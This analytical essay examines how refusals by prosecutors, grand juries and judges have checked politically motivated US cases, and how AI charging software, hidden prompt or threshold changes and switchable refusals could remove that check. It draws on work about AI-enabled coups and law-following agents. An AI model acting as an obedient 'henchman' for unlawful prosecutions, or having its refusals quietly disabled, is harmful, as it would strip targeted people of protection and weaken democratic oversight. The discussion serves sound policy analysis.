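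The career prosecutors had not stopped the indictments, but their absence made the indictments easier to dismiss. In November 2025 Judge Cameron McGowan Currie dismissed both cases because Bondi had appointed Halligan unlawfully. An attorney general can fill the post on an interim basis for four months, and Siebert had already used them up. Bondi had tried to fix the defect by approving Halligan's actions afterwards, but Currie rejected this and considered the defect particularly serious because no other prosecutor had presented the cases or signed the indictments, according to Law&Crime's *Pam Bondi's time travel meant she 'obtained and signed' Comey, James indictments*. The indictments might have survived if a career prosecutor had signed them alongside Halligan.

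The government argues that any "attorney for the government" may sign an indictment and that Bondi could have made Halligan a special attorney instead, according to Law&Crime's *DOJ refuses to take 'strong medicine'*. If she had, the career prosecutors' opposition might have achieved nothing.

An appeals court heard the government's case on 15 September 2026. *4th Circ. Appears Split On Reviving Comey, James Indictments* (Foretek, 2026) reports that two of the three judges appeared to agree that the improper appointment invalidated the indictments. IBTimes UK's *Trump DOJ Chief Vows 'We Will Not Back Down'*, published after the November elections, still describes both cases as unresolved. If the government wins, Comey will argue that the time limit on his charge has passed, which the Justice Department disputes.

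The government's fallback argument is that by approving Halligan's work, Bondi in effect obtained and signed the indictments herself. If courts accepted this, it could matter well beyond these two cases, because a single official might be able to adopt a large batch of charges that nobody below her had validly signed. Grand juries would still have to approve federal felony charges, but the signature would offer even less protection than it does now.

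### Refusals by grand juries and judges

Some of the firmest refusals have come from members of the public serving on grand juries. A federal grand jury has 16 to 23 members, who hear the prosecution's evidence in private, and at least 12 must agree before it can indict. Chapman reports in *Blanche brushing off bungled plan to indict Dems outrages ex-prosecutor* that Todd Blanche, now the attorney general, acknowledged that a Washington grand jury had refused to indict six Democratic lawmakers. The lawmakers had released a video urging service members to refuse illegal orders.

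Blanche said that such failures happen regularly under any administration. Joyce Vance, a former federal prosecutor and a critic of the department, replied that no grand jury had refused her in 25 years. Hers is only one career, but her account is plausible because grand jurors hear only the prosecutor's side and need to find only probable cause.

| Who refused | What the refusal did | Latest known position |
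|---|---|---|
| Prosecutors told to drop the Adams case | Delayed the motion by days and exposed the reasons behind it | The case is over for good |
| Virginia prosecutors who opposed charging Comey and James | Left one person to obtain both indictments | A judge dismissed both, and the appeal is undecided |
| Grand jurors whom the department asked to indict James again | Stopped the new attempts | No new indictment |
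| Grand jurors in the case of the six lawmakers | Stopped the charges | Trump has renewed his demand for them |
| A judge who dismissed a complaint against two former FBI officials | Stopped the case at an early stage | The department may still ask a grand jury to indict |

Prosecutors can sometimes start a case without a grand jury, as they did when they charged two former FBI officials through a criminal complaint. Investigators normally use a complaint when they urgently need to arrest someone. Magistrate Judge Zia Faruqui asked why prosecutors had used one here, then dismissed it on 2 November 2026 and called the case "weaponization", according to Associated Press' *Judge cites ‘weaponization’ in tossing charges for ex-FBI agents accused of lying* (2026). An FBI agent who had worked on the case testified that he had worried people would see the investigation as political. He had not refused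 the work, but he could tell the judge how the investigation began.

In October 2026 the department opened a third case against Comey, over an alleged leak ten years earlier. It filed a criminal information, a charging document that no grand jury reviews. Comey's lawyers say that special counsel John Durham recommended in 2018 that nobody be charged over the disclosure (Tucker, Durkin Richer and Kunzelman, *DOJ Plans New Case Against Comey*). The law professor Jack Goldsmith argues that the statute required an indictment within ten years. The department replies that filing an information stops the ten-year period from running and that several appeals courts have approved the practice. In November Comey was still waiting for a judge to rule on this (Burris, *'Obviously a sham'*). If he wins, the prosecutors who declined the case years ago will have helped to end it, because the deadline passed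 in the meantime.

Grand juries don't always protect the president's opponents. Comey is also under indictment in North Carolina for allegedly threatening Trump with a photograph of seashells arranged as "86 47". He has pleaded not guilty, and the trial will not take place before 2027.

### How many lawyers an order needs

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that anyone trying to seize power has so far needed many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some of them could refuse. AI systems that did these people's work and obeyed one leader would remove that obstacle. Crosswell, a former trial attorney in the Justice Department's anti-corruption section, assumed that such cooperation was still necessary when he wrote "You will fail without their support" in *My Resignation Letter*.

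That assumption doesn't hold for an individual political case. Ending the Adams case took three signatures, and charging Comey took one. Software that wrote a perfect indictment would have saved Halligan some drafting. According to The Daily Beast's *Goon Grilled by Judges Over Trump’s Beauty Queen Prosecutor*, the James indictment placed James's home in "Brooklyn, NJ", a mistake the software might have caught. But it could not have made Halligan's appointment lawful or gotten a grand jury to indict James a second time.

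Labour matters much more when a government wants thousands of charges at once. Suppose it orders an office of 100 prosecutors to charge 10,000 demonstrators with blocking a road within a month. Each prosecutor can prepare 100 charges from the police files in that time. If software drafts the charges, a prosecutor who spends 4.8 minutes on each can approve 100 a day, or 2,000 in 20 working days. If w prosecutors are willing and each can handle c charges, the office files w × c charges, up to the 10,000 the government wants.

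| Willing prosecutors | Charges filed without software | Charges filed with software |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 40 | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| 5 | 500 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 100 | 2,000 |

When an office uses software, the first 95 prosecutors to refuse prevent no charges, whereas without it each refusal would prevent 100, at least until the office found a replacement.

These numbers cover only the charging step. Police officers still have to identify the demonstrators and describe what each one did, and some officers may refuse. Federal felony charges would have to go through a grand jury, but a grand jury that heard 100 cases in a six-hour day would have 3.6 minutes for each. Blocking a road would more likely be a misdemeanour, for which federal prosecutors don't need a grand jury.

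Trials would be a bigger obstacle. If only 5 per cent of the demonstrators insisted on one, the five willing prosecutors would face 500 trials, or about two years of work each at a week per trial. Witnesses would have to appear, and defence lawyers would ask how anyone had reviewed 10,000 files in a month. Defendants could therefore halt the campaign by refusing to plead guilty, even if hardly any prosecutors had resisted it.

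But a government that wants to frighten its opponents may not need convictions. Andrew McCarthy, a conservative commentator whom Burris quotes, accuses the Justice Department of using investigations to inflict anxiety, expense and humiliation on people it has no good case against. Someone who is charged can also lose their job or be barred from further protests as a condition of bail. Where a fixed fine or penal order becomes final unless the accused objects, the authorities can punish thousands of people with few trials. Software would weaken refusal most under these procedures, because they remove the later stages at which other people could resist.

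Software would make less difference to an order to drop cases, because letting 10,000 files expire takes almost no work. Ho's opinion shows how little a judge can do when prosecutors abandon a case already in court, and grand juries don't review declinations either. But software could hide a selective decision, for instance by ranking an ally's case so low in the queue that it expires.

### Choosing who stays

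A leader who needs only five lawyers can choose them carefully. Governments can do this without AI. The Justice Department has already lost thousands of career employees, according to WHYY's *Trump’s Justice Department faces a new era of scrutiny*, though not all of them left for political reasons. PBS News' *Trump's 'grand conspiracy' probe presses on with subpoenas* (2026) describes a politically charged investigation that continued after its lead prosecutor left, so losing even a senior lawyer need not stop a case.

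American law limits these choices, but slowly. The Justice Department fired Maurene Comey, a Manhattan prosecutor and James Comey's daughter, in July 2025 without giving a reason. In October 2026 a judge ruled the firing unlawful and awarded her back pay until the date she took another job, according to CBS News' *Maurene Comey, James Comey's daughter, was unlawfully fired, judge rules*. The judge did not decide whether the firing was political. The department plans to appeal, and it can still dismiss prosecutors if it follows civil-service rules, according to IBTimes UK's *Judge Rules Trump DOJ Unlawfully Fired Maurene Comey*. CBS News' *Appeals court says federal prosecutor who subpoenaed Letitia James was unlawfully appointed* reports that an appeals court found the top federal prosecutor in northern New York was serving unlawfully when he subpoenaed James.

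Leaders also misjudge people. Sassoon became head of the Manhattan office under the same administration whose order she refused only three weeks later. She had clerked for Justice Antonin Scalia, a conservative hero, and nobody could easily dismiss her as a political opponent.

A leader's misjudgments about who will obey an improper order matter less in a small team. Suppose each lawyer the leader picks has a one-in-five chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that nobody refuses is then 0.8ⁿ for a team of n lawyers, which is about one in three for a team of five and practically zero for a team of 100. In real offices people influence each other, so refusals would cluster, but a small team would still be more likely to contain no refusers.

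Replacing prosecutors with software makes an order harder to expose as well as harder to obstruct. Sassoon could not stop the Adams dismissal, but she could describe a meeting she had attended. If five loyal lawyers and a program handle a campaign of charges, fewer people know about the order and can later write a letter, speak to a reporter or testify.

At present, a government that drives out experienced prosecutors makes it harder to bring more prosecutions, because the remaining lawyers have to do the extra work. Software would make losing those staff less of an obstacle. This seems a more realistic danger than a prosecutor's office with no humans in it, because a government could still have a lawyer sign every charge while needing far fewer lawyers.

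### Changing every charge through one setting

So far, changing charging decisions has required one person to give an order and another to obey it. A change to an office's software can alter thousands of these decisions without any prosecutor receiving an order.

Suppose an office gets 50,000 files a year, and its software marks a file "charge" when it estimates at least a 60 per cent chance of conviction. The chief prosecutor lowers the threshold to 55 per cent. If 4 per cent of files fall between the two figures, the software will recommend charges in 2,000 more cases a year. To get the same result without the software, the chief would have to tell prosecutors to charge weaker cases, and they could ask why, object, or leak the instruction. When the chief changes the software instead, prosecutors see the same screen as the day before, and those who usually accept its recommendations will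 charge more people.

The instructions in a language model's prompt work the same way. An administrator might add "Treat blocking a road as obstruction unless the file shows an emergency," which would decide a disputed legal question for every demonstrator in the office's files. A priority list can also protect people. If the office moves fraud by building contractors to the bottom of the queue, a contractor who is friendly with the chief prosecutor benefits without anyone naming him.

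*The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025), by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, connects this kind of control to a long-running constitutional dispute over the "unitary executive" theory, which holds that the president may direct everyone in the executive branch. In practice, no president could supervise so many officials, who interpret instructions differently, work slowly or quietly resist. Rozenshtein argues that AI could put the theory into practice by applying one person's preferences to decisions throughout the government. Federal charging would be an obvious place to do this, since one department sets policy for prosecutors across the country.

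In a local office, control might go to someone else. The chief prosecutor may choose the threshold, a technician may edit the prompt, and the company that supplies the model may replace it with a version that produces harsher recommendations from the same files. None of them signs the charge against the woman with the headphones, and the prosecutor who does may not know that last month's version would have recommended diversion.

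Central changes can be proper. Voters elect most American chief prosecutors partly to set priorities, as Suffolk County's did in deciding to stop prosecuting many minor offences. New Jersey lowered a score in its detention rules, and a Dutch minister raised the penalties that software calculated for a long list of offences. But those authorities published their changes, and prosecutors could depart from the results. A secret change offers neither protection, and even a published one may hide its target. Anyone who read an instruction to charge members of a named opposition party would see whom it targeted, but an instruction to prioritise offences near government buildings might look neutral while affecting mostly the same people.

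Software can make this sort of manipulation easier to prove than a superior's remark in a corridor, if the office keeps every version of its settings. Outsiders could run old files through the settings from before and after a change and count how many results differ. But somebody outside the chain of command needs access to the versions, or the person who changed the threshold could also delete the evidence.

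### China's chain of command

A Chinese prosecutor already has less room to refuse, because higher procuratorates direct lower ones and the Communist Party leads the whole system. A prosecutor can tell a superior that the evidence is too weak, and procuratorates regularly reject police requests. But a prosecutor who resigned over a political order could hardly expect a judge to quote the resignation letter in a published opinion and criticise the national leadership's motives.

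Since 2015, Chinese rules have required judges and prosecutors to record officials' attempts to interfere in their cases. The rules give some protection against a local official who wants to save a relative, but much less against an instruction that comes through the official hierarchy, because such an instruction counts as leadership rather than interference.

Chinese prosecutors would therefore lose less formal independence to software than American ones, but they could still lose informal independence. A national policy normally passes through thousands of local offices, which apply it at different speeds. The rise in declined cases around the "careful prosecution" policy, for example, took about three years. A change to shared drafting software could shift its recommendations towards leniency or a crackdown in a day. Shanghai's planned checks, which flag departures from the police's view,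 would also show managers which prosecutors had been slow to follow the change.

Central control sometimes protects suspects from local abuse, as when the top procuratorate guided a local office to drop a case that rested on a forged tip-off. A shared system could also protect suspects by flagging weak cases that local police were pressing too hard. But if the pressure came from the top, there would be nobody higher up to intervene.

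### Software that declines unlawful work

Software could also strengthen refusal. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues discuss AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. They contrast "AI henchmen", which obey their users even when the law forbids the act, with law-following agents, which are designed not to perform illegal actions. They consider law-following design especially important where governments use agents to exercise public power, because a human official can at least refuse an illegal order. Davidson and colleagues also want developers and governments to adopt rules against using AI to seize power and to have auditors check systems for hidden loyalties.

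In a prosecutor's office, a law-following system might draft a charge only if the file contained evidence for each element of the offence. If a superior wanted the woman with the headphones charged with actual bodily harm as a favour to the shop's owner, the software could flag that a graze doesn't meet the usual standard, withhold the draft and log the request. It would have no job to lose, and it would handle the thousandth improper request like the first. A junior prosecutor might find it easier to resist if the software had already flagged the problem.

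The software would also apply a published rule to people whom officials might favour or dislike. This matters because human discretion also has a poor record. In 1955 a Mississippi grand jury declined to indict two white men for kidnapping Emmett Till, a Black 14-year-old, although they had admitted taking him. In Ho's account of the Adams case, officials also used discretion when they sought the dismissal, to favour a mayor whose help they wanted. A system that compared each decision with similar cases could flag a missing charge against an ally or an unusual charge against an opponent.

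The recent American cases show where such a system would struggle. The order to drop the Adams case was probably not illegal in a way that software could recognise. Ho thought the department's reasons were bad, but he had no power to make it prosecute. He granted the dismissal on stricter terms. Sassoon refused because she could not make the argument in good faith. A language model has no professional oath and no reputation with the judge. If its designers had told it to decline only clearly illegal requests, it might well have drafted the motion.

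The third Comey case raises a similar problem. A program can easily calculate that ten years have passed, but it can't settle whether a criminal information stops the limitations period from running, because lawyers disagree and a judge has yet to decide. If the software blocks every charge that rests on a disputed reading of the law, it will block many legitimate ones, but if it allows any reading that a competent lawyer could defend, it will rarely stop a determined superior.

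The software also depends on what the file says. If someone changes "graze" to "deep cut", a charge of actual bodily harm will look justified. And if a chief prosecutor protects a friend by leaving the file unopened, the software receives no request to refuse, so the office would need a separate check for files that should have moved forward but didn't.

Recording superiors' pressure on prosecutors has similar limits. Sassoon wrote that Bove rebuked a member of her team for taking notes at their January meeting and had the notes collected at the end. A secure log would preserve a request that a superior typed into the case system, but it would miss one made in a meeting, which is how Bove gave the Washington lawyers their one-hour deadline. Superiors who know that the system keeps a record will probably give improper instructions outside it.

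### Who could switch the refusal off

A superior can fire a prosecutor who refuses an order but can't change her conscience. Whoever controls a software system's settings may be able to stop it from refusing and keep the rest of it working. A government might also buy a different model, or tell the supplier to treat certain requests as lawful.

An administration might not need to change the software to overcome its refusal. An executive order of February 2025 makes the president's and the attorney general's opinions on questions of law binding on all executive-branch employees. If designers built a federal charging system to follow the law as the executive branch interprets it, the attorney general could overcome a refusal by issuing a legal opinion. The system would still stop a local prosecutor from breaking department rules, but it would not stop the leaders who write those rules.

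The designers could tie the system to court rulings instead. That would work for settled questions, such as the elements of theft, but courts often rule months or years after a charge. Currie took about two months to dismiss the first Comey and James cases, and the appeal has taken almost a year. A judge who controlled the software directly would also help decide whom the government prosecutes, which Ho said was not a court's role.

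If the supplier kept control, it could block lawful charges, a power over public prosecution that no voter had given it. A supplier that depended on government contracts might also give way under pressure. Splitting control seems more promising. A legislature could require two separate bodies to approve any change to the legal limits, and make the office tell its prosecutors, and later the defence, what had changed. In an emergency the office could turn the software off and charge cases by hand, which would bring back the need for many willing prosecutors.

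A legislature could also preserve that need directly by limiting how many charges one lawyer may approve. With a limit of 20 a day, each prosecutor in the demonstration example could approve 400 a month, so the government would need 25 willing prosecutors instead of five. The extra salaries would use up some of the savings from the software. The limit would have to be in a statute, because a chief prosecutor could lift an office policy the day before a mass arrest.
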